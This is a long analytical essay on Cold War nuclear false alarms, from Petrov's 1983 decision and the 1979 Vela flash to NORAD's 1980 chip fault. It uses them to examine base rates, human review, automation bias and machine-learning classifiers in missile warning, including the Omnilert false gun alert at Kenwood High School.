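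Petrov's doubt that a real attack would involve only five missiles had a similar weakness. His doubt was reasonable and he was right, but an enemy who knew that officers dismissed small attacks could launch only a few missiles first.

A safer design adds a third output, "unfamiliar", which passes the case to people or another sensor without raising or cancelling an alarm. A new kind of attack and a new natural phenomenon can both produce inputs with low density under the familiar data, so low density alone cannot distinguish them. To decide between them, someone has to estimate how probable the signal would be under each explanation.

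### The double flash of 1979

The dispute over a possible nuclear test shows how hard that comparison can be. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light from the direction of the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a very short first flash, dims as its shock wave hides the hot gas inside, and brightens again when the shock wave becomes transparent. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, all from known nuclear tests.

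The White House asked a panel of scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine the signal. In 1980 the panel concluded that it was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. The satellite's two light sensors had disagreed about the second flash in a way the panel had not found in earlier signals. A light source close to the satellite could explain the disagreement, because each sensor would see it differently. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

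The panel was in effect testing for an unfamiliar input, with only 41 familiar examples. If the new signal came from the same distribution as these, the chance that it would show the largest disagreement of all 42 signals is one in 42, or 2.4%. But if analysts examine ten independent characteristics, the chance that the new signal sets a record in at least one is 21%. A record is therefore weak evidence by itself, although a value far beyond all the earlier ones would be stronger.

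To support the meteoroid explanation, the disagreement also had to be more probable under it than under the nuclear one, because a signal that is unusual for an explosion may be even more unusual for meteoroid debris. The 41 tests gave some idea of the signals explosions produce, but there was no comparable set of double flashes from debris.

Two physicists, Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer, argued in 2017 that the signal did fit a nuclear explosion. They pointed out that the two sensors had also diverged during the second flash of confirmed explosions, although later in the flash. In 2018 they added evidence from other sources, including radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep and reports of underwater sound. The iodine is especially useful because sunlight on debris could not have produced it. Together these findings make a test the more likely explanation. However,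 no country has admitted to one, and some of the underwater sound data was still classified when they wrote.

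## How much a confident alarm should be believed

The scientists who argued over the 1979 flash compared how probable the signal was under each explanation. Estimating whether an alarm is true also requires the *base rate*, meaning how often the event occurs. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even if a sensor gives no alarm on almost every day without an attack, nearly all of its alarms can still be false.

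### The odds before and after an alarm

Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of information. In terms of odds, it is

P(attack | alarm) / P(no attack | alarm) = [P(attack) / P(no attack)] × [P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack)].

The first factor on the right is the *prior odds*, the odds of an attack before the alarm. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strong the alarm is as evidence of an attack.

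Suppose attacks happen once a century on average, and a detector never misses one but gives a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days. The prior odds of an attack on any day are 1 to 36,524, and the likelihood ratio is 1/0.001, or 1,000. After an alarm, the odds are 1,000 to 36,524, so the probability that the alarm is true is about 2.7%. In a century, the detector would give about 37 false alarms and one real one.

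A high confidence score does not change this by itself. Suppose a network learned from equal numbers of attack days and quiet days and is perfectly calibrated on them. When it reports an attack with 99.9% confidence, the odds are 999 to 1, which is also the likelihood ratio because the training days were evenly split. Multiplying this ratio by the real-world prior odds again gives a probability of about 2.7%. The 99.9% is correct only for the training days, where attacks are far more common than in the world, an extreme case of label shift. Engineers could correct the score if they knew the base rate, but nobody knows how often nuclear attacks occur. If the rate were one in a thousand years, the probability would be 0.27%.

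A crisis raises the prior probability of an attack. It may also raise the false-alarm rate, for instance if staff lower their thresholds or the other side holds exercises.

| Chance of an attack that day | Alarm is true, with 0.1% false alarms a day | Alarm is true, with 1% false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 36,525 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 50% |

The same message from the same computer can thus deserve very different responses in different weeks. When a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display in November 1979, tensions were low and there was some scepticism from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's point that the false alarms of that period could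 have ended worse during a confrontation with Moscow.

### How often officers had to decide

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators, has the best public figures on ambiguous warnings. When a sensor picked up something that needed checking, duty officers at four command posts held a *missile display conference*. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, a *missile attack conference*, would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

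Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, summarises the figures as roughly 1,500 to 2,000 display conferences a year, fewer than 100 of them about potential threats, and all set off by external physical signals. This summary is a little loose. The senators counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, a pace of more than 4,300 a year. They separately counted conferences about possible threats to North America, with 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, which was on course to pass 100 for the year. They traced the routine conferences either to a physical phenomenon or to a change in the sensors' own configuration, so an unknown share had no external cause.

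These numbers allow a rough estimate of how likely a conference was to concern a real attack. At one attack a century, the expected number of attacks in those eighteen months is 0.015. If an attack were certain to lead to a conference, the chance for each of the 147 conferences about possible threats was about 1 in 10,000. Only four threat assessment conferences took place in the same period, so the same calculation gives each of them a chance of about 1 in 270, which is higher but still very low.

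Real objects triggered two of those four conferences. In October 1979 a radar on the American west coast detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a launch and a point of impact. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and the system calculated an unusual threat area for one of them. The simulated attack of November 1979 and the faulty chip of June 1980 triggered the other two conferences.

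### What an officer knows that the computer does not

People can add evidence that did not come from the sensor. If this evidence E is independent of the alarm once we know whether there is an attack, it multiplies the odds of an attack by a further factor of P(E | attack) / P(E | no attack).

Petrov made rough judgements of this kind in 1983. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), briefings had taught him to expect a massive American attack, and the monitors showed five missiles. If one real attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, and nine false alarms in ten would show so few, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.9, or 1 to 18. Starting from even odds, the probability of a real attack would then fall to about 5%.

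The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* reports that Petrov also relied on the lack of confirmation from ground radar, which he considered more dependable than the satellites. The radars could detect missiles only well after launch, and Russia Matters gives him ten minutes to decide. In the first minutes, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. It became strong evidence only once missiles should have come over the horizon. Petrov told the BBC that he felt relief after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

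Accounts often list the system's newness as another of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. Russia Matters mentions only as background that Oko had entered service before it was fully ready. But Petrov was deputy head of the department that worked on the system's algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting its software, so he knew its condition better than most duty officers would have. A new system's false-alarm rate is uncertain and probably high. If Oko's was 1% a day instead of 0.1%, any alarm was ten times weaker as evidence.

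Together, the small number of missiles and the higher false-alarm rate would reduce a 50% probability of an attack to about 0.6%. Petrov remembered his estimate as 50-50. Either he started from a much higher probability, which is understandable with a siren sounding and the word "launch" on a red screen, or he trusted his reasons less than the invented numbers here imply.

A small attack looked implausible to him, but an alarm that reports a large attack can also be false. In November 1979 a military assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, and then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. A minute before he meant to wake the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The alarm came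 from a simulation written to resemble the attack that officers expected, so an officer who judged it by size alone would have believed it.

During the moon alarm of 1960, officers at NORAD reportedly used evidence that radar could not have supplied. In the popular account, the deputy commander, Canadian Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. Khrushchev was indeed there that week for the United Nations General Assembly. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war while its leader is in the enemy's largest city, so his visit lowered the prior probability of an attack.

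### How much depended on Petrov

Podvig disputes the popular claim that the Soviet Union would have counterattacked if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. He argues that it did not plan to launch missiles on a warning alone and expected to absorb an attack before retaliating. During the 1980s it began to prepare for launching while under attack, but that option also required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, where three higher levels assessed it, ending with the General Staff. At most, they could issue a preliminary command that put the forces in a condition to retaliate.

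Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, also played down the decision in the Los Angeles Times article, though for a slightly different reason. He thought the leadership would have waited for the radars. By both accounts, a launch on the satellites' evidence was very unlikely, and both men know the Soviet forces far better than most people who retell the story. But they describe how the system was supposed to work, and no one ever tested it with a confirmed alarm in a tense month. Podvig grants that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. He considers Petrov's decision courageous because the system's designers were proud of leaving the assessment to computers.

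Others could already see the alarm, and Petrov added his judgement of it. The BBC's article states that he decided not to report the missiles, but a few paragraphs later it describes him telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction.

### The false numbers of June 1980

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 28 May 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed 2,020 missiles, and one at a reserve command post in Maryland showed 9,000. The screens cleared within seconds and nobody called a conference. Investigators later blamed a chip that replaced zeros with twos, but Podvig notes that this does not explain the 9,000.

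He has reconstructed the next alarm from declassified documents that disagree on some details. At 2:25 on the morning of 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 SAC ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything, and SAC had the engines shut down at about 2:29. Then the false numbers returned. SAC's display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles at 2:31, and the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched missiles at 2:37. One display, probably the Pentagon's, later showed that 220 missiles had already landed, which people in the building could have checked without radar.

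The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference at 2:39, and a minute later NORAD assessed the information as false. He still raised it to a threat assessment conference at 2:49. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes later, and the conference ended at 2:57. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false numbers appeared again and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. That day's conference ended within four minutes of the first display, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

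Hart and Goldwater report three reasons why officers disbelieved the numbers. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the displays at different command posts did not match. The mismatch is especially strong evidence of a false alarm because all the displays were supposed to repeat one message from NORAD, so a real attack would have produced the same count on each.

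Why, then, did crews start their engines? Believing an alarm and acting on it are separate questions. Let B be the loss that an action prevents if the attack is real, and C the cost of taking it needlessly. The action is worthwhile if

p > C / (B + C),

where p is the probability of an attack. If losing the bombers on the ground is 1,000 times as bad as starting their engines for nothing, crews should start them whenever p exceeds about 0.1%. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, defended the practice to Carter in similar terms, in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive. Because the bombers had to escape within minutes, he wrote, their alert status had to rise on any indication of a missile attack. For launching missiles, C is enormous and the threshold is close to certainty.

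This justifies the first alert, on 3 June, better than the one on 6 June, because by then everyone knew that the display could show missiles when there were none. If false numbers are as likely on a quiet day as during an attack, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the alarm does not change the prior probability of an attack. At one attack a century, that probability is far below 0.1%.

### Does a person in the loop help?

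Podvig concludes from these events that keeping a person in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Operators follow checklists, and here they gave weight to a display of random numbers although the satellites and radars showed no attack. He asks readers to imagine that the display had instead shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. Calling NORAD might not have settled anything if nobody there knew how the program had reached its answer.

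Hart and Goldwater drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the electronics failed, but people recognised the error within minutes and nobody took an irrevocable step. The two readings are compatible because officers judged the numbers correctly and quickly, but their judgement did not stop the procedures. The senators say the threat assessment conference was held to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, and the timeline supports him, since NORAD had assessed the data as false nine minutes before the conference.

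The record of correct dismissals also provides limited reassurance. The senators counted 147 conferences about possible threats over eighteen months, and none led to an irrevocable mistake. If each conference carried the same independent risk, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 2% per conference. For the four threat assessment conferences, the same calculation allows a risk as high as 53%. The real risks were surely lower, because a launch required many further decisions, but the count alone cannot establish that. It also cannot establish whether officers would have recognised a real attack, because none occurred and dismissing every alarm would have produced the same record.

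The errors of June 1980 were also easy to spot because the missile counts kept changing, contradicted each other and had no support from any sensor. Podvig's hypothetical AI assessment would be harder to reject if it were the same on every screen and drew on the sensor data that officers use to check it. June 1980 is therefore weak evidence that people would catch a plausible error.

The repairs suggest that human judgement counted for more once the same people had better information and permission to use it. Before the incident, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's numbers with data that came straight from the sensors. NORAD also stopped sending test messages in the format of a real warning, and installed a display so that it could see what it was transmitting, which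 it previously could not.

### Classifiers that hand over a decision

Engineers can also build a learned classifier that leaves some decisions to a person. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for the simplest case. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and asking a person counts as a loss of c, the classifier should answer only when it gives its most likely answer a probability of at least 1 − c. At c = 0.05, it answers when that probability is 95% or higher and refers the other cases to a person.

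Declining to answer on some inputs can considerably reduce a classifier's errors on familiar data. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let an ImageNet network name five possible categories for each photograph. By answering on only about 60% of the photographs, the network could keep its error rate on those to 2%, with a guarantee that holds with 99.9% probability. The guarantee assumes that later photographs come from the same distribution.

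A rule based only on the classifier's confidence ignores how often the person is right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained classifiers on examples that included experts' answers, so that the classifier could learn where an expert tends to do better. A classifier that is 80% sure should answer if people are right about such inputs 70% of the time, but one that is 90% sure should usually leave the decision to a person if people are right 98% of the time.

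Both methods miss confident errors, which matter most here. A network that classifies a tomato as an apple with 99.995% confidence will never refer the image to a person. A missile classifier would have to send every reported attack to a person, however high its confidence. The remaining difficulty would be whether that person could still disagree with the classifier.

A recent experiment suggests that training people to question AI output does not fully protect them from its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each case. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations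 available to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small, but the gap was well beyond what chance would explain.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on short reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Compared with working without an assistant, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback on each puzzle did not eliminate the effect.

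Neither experiment closely resembles a warning centre. The doctors and puzzle-solvers had good reason to expect useful answers from a modern assistant, whereas duty officers in 1980 saw false indications nearly every day. People who receive mostly false alarms may instead dismiss a true one. The experiments are better evidence about a future system that is nearly always right, because its users would have little practice rejecting its output.

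### The alert at Kenwood High School

A false alarm at a Maryland school shows how a confident wrong output can still be acted on after people have rejected it. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, a program that searches images from more than 7,000 cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old with a bag of Doritos who was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The alert had a confidence of 90%, according to the students' later lawsuit, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

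Omnilert staff saw the image first. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that they verified it within seconds, because it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the school system. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police officer assigned to school safety had reviewed and cancelled it.

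The school's principal had received the alert too. An investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, reported in The Baltimore Banner, found that she opened it from a text message and enlarged the video on her phone, which could hide the message announcing the cancellation. At 7:17 she contacted the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, he called the local precinct, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The report left out that the alert was for a possible gun in a picture and that it had been cancelled. Officers pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and found no weapon.

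The school system says the principal did not know about the cancellation, while the lawsuit alleges that she overrode it, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The suit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. It is also unclear what the program reacted to. The company mentioned the lighting, the colours on the bag and how Allen held it, but the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand.

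Fifteen people received the alert. Adding reviewers makes a false response less likely if all of them must approve an alarm, but more likely if any one of them can call the police. If each of the fifteen has a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and acting on the alert, there is a 14% chance that at least one will. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to security staff, and its head of school safety told the Banner that this helps prevent such misunderstandings.

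The program produced frequent false alerts, though few per camera. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 a day. Across 7,000 cameras, that is a 0.17% chance per camera per day, close to the imaginary missile detector's 0.1%. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of several thousand alerts required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99% false positives, which is not quite the same, because a toy gun may not require police either. Still, if many of those alerts had scores near 90%, the score cannot have been the probability that a student had a gun.

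Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun would be worse than a false alarm. That low threshold is defensible, but it does not prevent every miss. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the system failed to detect a hidden gun before a fatal school shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. A low threshold also makes human review the main protection against false alarms, so a cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert. The inspector general recommended that the county review how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the students filed a lawsuit in the county's circuit court in November 2026. They are asking for a halt to the system's use until training and protocols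 improve. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

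## How far the comparison between warning sensors and AI classifiers holds

As far as public sources show, the warning systems of 1960 and 1983 contained no machine learning, but writers on AI still cite their false alarms as warnings about it. The AI Incident Database lists the Soviet alarm among AI failures as Incident 27, "Nuclear False Alarm", without an argument that it belongs there. One of the texts filed under the incident, Wikipedia's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* (2003), describes satellites, sunlight and computers but no machine learning. Another, from Russia Matters, calls the 1960 moon alarm "comparable".

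Other writers have used the 1983 case for different purposes. Sankaran's *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019) proposes an AI program that, like Petrov, would look for evidence that an alert is false, and would then present it to frightened decision-makers. Tamburrini's *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (2023) ends a critique of AI in early warning with Petrov's remark about five missiles, as an example of the common sense that AI lacks. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) imagines a sergeant in 2028 who gets a warning from a learned system, cannot look at the raw data, and wonders whether this is his "Colonel Petrov moment". It uses the story to argue for a slower launch policy. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), a Chatham House article, Messmer cites 1983 to explain why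 a neural network's false positive would be dangerous, although she also thinks AI could give leaders more time to decide.

None of the four explains in any detail why an error in a Soviet program of 1983 is evidence about a neural network. An argument for that would go roughly as follows:

1. A warning system is a classifier with a fixed set of answers.
2. The natural phenomena that fooled it lay outside what its engineers had built it for.
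3. It answered anyway, with high confidence.
4. Learned classifiers do the same, for relevantly similar reasons.
5. The old false alarms are therefore evidence about modern classifiers.

### Whether the classifier was the part that failed

If a classifier is anything that assigns each input one of a fixed set of answers, even a smoke detector is a classifier. The first premise is therefore true, but it gives little reason to expect a radar and a neural network to fail in the same way. Its one useful consequence is that a device limited to the outputs "attack" and "no attack" cannot indicate that an input is unusual.

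A more serious objection is that a warning system has many parts besides its classifier. In June 1980 the sensors correctly detected nothing, but a chip then corrupted the messages. In 1967 people misjudged the source of real radio noise. The moon alarm may be similar. If McManus is right, it was closer to a server crash than a misclassification, because the moon's readings did not fit the model of a threat and the warnings came from a computer overloaded with echoes.

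Even so, the system as a whole rated the moon as a threat, but the internal cause matters for the comparison. A typical image classifier does the same amount of arithmetic for every picture, so a large number of inputs may delay its answers but doesn't change them. The tracking software that supplies its inputs can still fill up, as the tracker on Barter Island nearly did with bird flocks. On McManus's account, then, the moon alarm is comparable to a failure in the software around a classifier.

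### What counts as outside

The second premise holds well only for the moon. It is false for the aurora, because engineers had measured auroras for years and the radar in North Dakota had a dedicated exclusion rule for them. It is doubtful for birds and for sunlight on clouds, because the designers expected some of both.

A defender could weaken the premise and say that each phenomenon lay outside the range in which the system's rules worked. That covers the strong aurora that appeared above its exclusion zone and the flocks that a tailwind carried past the speed threshold. But it also covers every other error. If "out-of-distribution" just means that the classifier was wrong, the term can't explain why it was wrong.

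Calling an input out-of-distribution explains a failure only if a person could have applied the label beforehand. An engineer who knew the radar's pulse rate in September 1960 could have asked which objects beyond 5,550 km return a detectable echo, and the moon would have been at the top of the list. Nobody outside Russia can do the same for the 1983 reflection, because the software's specification is not public. Until it is, calling the reflection out-of-distribution adds nothing to saying that the software misread it.

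Engineers can run this test properly on a learned classifier. Suppose a check flags 50 of 1,000 inputs as unfamiliar before anyone knows the right answers. The classifier turns out to be wrong on 20 of those 50 and on 19 of the other 950. The error rates are 40% and 2%, so the flag predicted errors. If an investigator instead waits for the results and then labels all 39 errors out-of-distribution, the perfect match between label and error is worthless as evidence, because the investigator used the errors to assign the labels.

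The second premise is harder even to state for models trained on very broad data. A large language model's training text probably includes several accounts of the 1960 alarm, and an image model's training set may include thousands of photographs of the moon, but both could lack radar echoes from it. Whether the moon is "inside" the distribution depends on whether one means the subject, the type of signal or the task, and outsiders usually cannot search the data to check.

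For such models, it is probably better to measure performance under a stated condition than to ask where the training distribution ends. Engineers could measure, for example, how often a model is right about echoes that take longer to return than the gap between pulses. Asking where the distribution ends still makes sense for a classifier trained only on recordings from one type of satellite, which is closer to what a missile-warning classifier would be.

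### How confident the old systems were

The evidence that the warning sensors reported high confidence in their false alarms is weak. The 99.9% figure for the 1960 alarm has no traceable source. The "highest" reliability grade for the 1983 alarm comes from Petrov's memory, and that grade may have measured something other than confidence. The test report gives no confidence score for the false tracks on Barter Island.

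It is much safer to assume only that the systems gave one of their usual answers with no sign that the input was unusual. This is true of the false tracks, and apparently of the 1960 and 1983 incidents. That assumption is enough for most of the argument, because an officer who gets no hint that an input is strange has no special reason to check it. Learned classifiers also often give a usual answer with no such sign, though their average confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar images.

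### Rules that people can read

The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, and Messmer raises the obvious objection to it. She distinguishes rules-based systems, whose decisions are consistent and repeatable, from neural networks, whose decisions are hard to understand and may not be repeatable. Oko's software was almost certainly rules-based, so her example of a dangerous false positive comes from the type she considers more consistent. Consistency did not protect against the error, since the same program would presumably have misread the same sunlight again.

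Warning systems and classifiers also differ less in repeatability than they appear to. A trained network whose internal numbers stay fixed gives practically the same output each time it receives the same input, although chatbots usually add randomness when choosing words. Warning hardware can be less repeatable. In June 1980, NORAD waited three days for a faulty chip to repeat its error.

The rules in a warning sensor are still easier to read than a neural network. Tamburrini gives the example of a cat, which people recognise by its whiskers, ears, nose and tail, while a network may rely on scattered groups of pixels that mean nothing to a person. At Barter Island, engineers could read the rule for dropping a track, change one number in it, and predict roughly what the change would do, whereas a network has no single number they could change for the same purpose.

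How much this weakens the comparison depends on the repair. The moon gate would also work in front of a neural network, but the rewriting of Oko's program doesn't transfer, because engineers generally have to retrain a network to change its rule. Training on unusual examples can lower accuracy elsewhere, as Li and colleagues found. A readable rule also doesn't guarantee a predictable system. The rule that excluded the aurora in North Dakota was simple, but a separate study was needed to explain how echoes got past it.

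Tamburrini bases his case for odd machine errors on *adversarial examples*, inputs that researchers alter slightly to cause a mistake. Such alterations have led networks to label a school bus as an ostrich and a model turtle as a rifle. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign until a network classified it as a 30 mph speed limit sign. These results are good evidence that networks use features people do not. They are poor evidence about natural phenomena such as the effects of the moon and sun on sensors, because the researchers searched for alterations that worked and natural phenomena are not selected to cause errors.

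An attacker can find a rare error much sooner than it would occur by chance. Suppose that one in a billion possible small disturbances makes a network report a missile. An attacker with access to the network may find one within minutes, while a sensor that processes a million randomly disturbed inputs a day would encounter one about every 1,000 days. The closest historical parallel to an adversarial example is the jamming that people suspected in 1967, which turned out not to be happening.

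Warning sensors and AI classifiers can fail for the same reasons when the problem lies in the measurements. Identical readings from the moon and a missile, or a threshold set for low noise, can make a classifier fail whether an engineer wrote its rule or training produced it. Trained networks can also have two other problems. Their softmax scores can grow with distance from the training data, and they can fail to learn features that their training task did not need. The Cold War alarms provide no evidence on how common these two problems are.

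### A sample chosen by memory

Even where sensors and classifiers fail for the same reasons, we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from a few famous cases. According to Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, NORAD estimated that computers and communication equipment produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these events before June 1980. The Soviet alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s, and the full account of the 1967 solar burst appeared almost 50 years later.

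A false alarm caused by the moon also makes a better story than one caused by a faulty chip. Suppose natural phenomena cause 1% of false alarms, and each of these is 100 times as likely to be retold as one with another cause. About half of the stories in circulation would then be about natural phenomena. The sample also contains no missed attacks, because no attack took place, and declassifying more records can't fill that gap.

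One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The 1960 moon alarm refutes the claim that a competent team will build everything its profession knows into a warning system. But that is a fact about engineers and the sky, and researchers can get far better evidence of how a neural network handles inputs nobody prepared it for by testing a network on thousands of unfamiliar images and counting the errors.

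So the old cases support only a narrower conclusion. They give us more reason to expect that a new sensor will encounter a natural signal its engineers forgot or underestimated, but they add very little to what experiments have already established about how networks respond.

### Machine learning in missile warning

The comparison's practical use depends on whether warning systems contain learned classifiers. The best candidate in service is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), American software that processes data from infrared warning satellites. Space Operations Command, the part of the US Space Force that operated the satellites, announced that on 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the second delivery of FORGE for use. In the announcement, the command mentioned greater speed, accuracy and automation, but not machine learning. Space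 Systems Command, which is responsible for acquiring the system, did not mention machine learning in its account either.

The contractor, SciTec (2025), is more forthcoming. It says in a press release that FORGE has "AI/ML throughout the stack", and that this makes the system more sensitive and lets it detect fainter threats sooner. SciTec had announced ten days earlier that it planned to sell itself to another company, so it had a good reason to advertise. But it also wrote the software, so its statement is fair evidence that some learned component is in use.

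It is not clear what that component does. "Throughout the stack" could cover anything from removing noise from an image to deciding whether a bright spot is a launch, and only the second is the kind of classification discussed here. A more sensitive system also picks up more faint clutter unless it has become better at rejecting it, and the press release gives no false-alarm rate.

In older systems, operators look at heat signatures and judge whether each is a threat, according to Paul Wloszek of the manufacturer L3Harris in SpaceNews' *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (2026). On the satellites his company builds for the Space Development Agency's Tracking Layer, on-board computers help pick out the signature of a hypersonic missile. He does not say whether those computers use machine learning.

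Proposals go further than anything the Space Force has confirmed. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended using AI for early warning, detecting launches and combining sensor data, partly in the hope of eliminating false detections. It also wanted people to keep making the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A request from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, resembles part of that recommendation. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes the planned software, the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". It is supposed to combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports, and to display results within five seconds, preferably two. Its alerts would include confidence scores and could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated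 process, or into a fully automated one. Companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond to the request, and no such system is in use yet.

Military Times mentions required improvements in speed and accuracy but no requirement for calibration. Engineers could check some of the software's confidence scores against later observations, such as its score for a blurred echo being two objects rather than one, but they could not check a score for "nuclear attack" this way.

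### Training without an attack

Falcone and colleagues expect developers to train on simulations because real launches are too rare, but neither Space Force announcement describes FORGE's training data.

A simulated missile is only as accurate as the intelligence used to model it. If analysts think a new missile's engine burns for three minutes but it burns for two, every simulated example repeats the mistake, and adding more examples will not reduce it. Falcone and colleagues worry in particular that a network trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

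Satellites record real clouds, fires and sunlight all day long, so a modern network may have years of harmless background in its training data, but no attacks. This is an important weakness in the analogy, because the historical alarms came from gaps in what the engineers had allowed for in the background. A network trained on a full year of recordings from Thule would have had well over a hundred moonrises to learn from.

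But the alarm at Thule came within a week of the radars entering service, and the Soviet one came nine months after Oko did, so neither finished system had yet produced a year of operational recordings. Engineers know least about a new sensor's background during its first year. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the U.S. Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares to field a new warning architecture. Old recordings may help to train software for the new satellites, but a different telescope in a different orbit produces different images of the same cloud.

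Secrecy reduces the supply of data further. At the conference SpaceNews covered, Devin Elder of Northrop Grumman said some agencies prefer to share finished, vetted products rather than raw data. Vetting presumably removes many of the doubtful signals that a classifier most needs to learn to reject.

Sankaran suggests training his sceptical program on past false alerts and system failures. Hart and Goldwater counted thousands of routine conferences, so there are plenty of harmless events to use. But none of these events was a real attack, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would score 100% on them and then dismiss a real attack. The program would also need to train on simulated attacks, with all the problems that simulations bring.

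### Podvig's objection to the whole subject

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig argues that the choice between old-fashioned technology and AI "doesn't matter that much", and that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more. Officers who assume that an attack could come at any minute will write procedures that reflect this, and the assumption will also affect their judgement when they have to depart from those procedures. In June 1980 the officers' checklists had no procedure for a display that nobody trusted, and they did not improvise one. The test message that failed had begun as a sensible idea, but it added a new way for the system to fail.

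He offers this tentatively and says he has not reviewed the literature on AI in nuclear decisions. His example also favours his conclusion, because officers in 1980 could check the false numbers against the sensors. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant who has no raw data to check, so he depends much more on the quality of the classifier.

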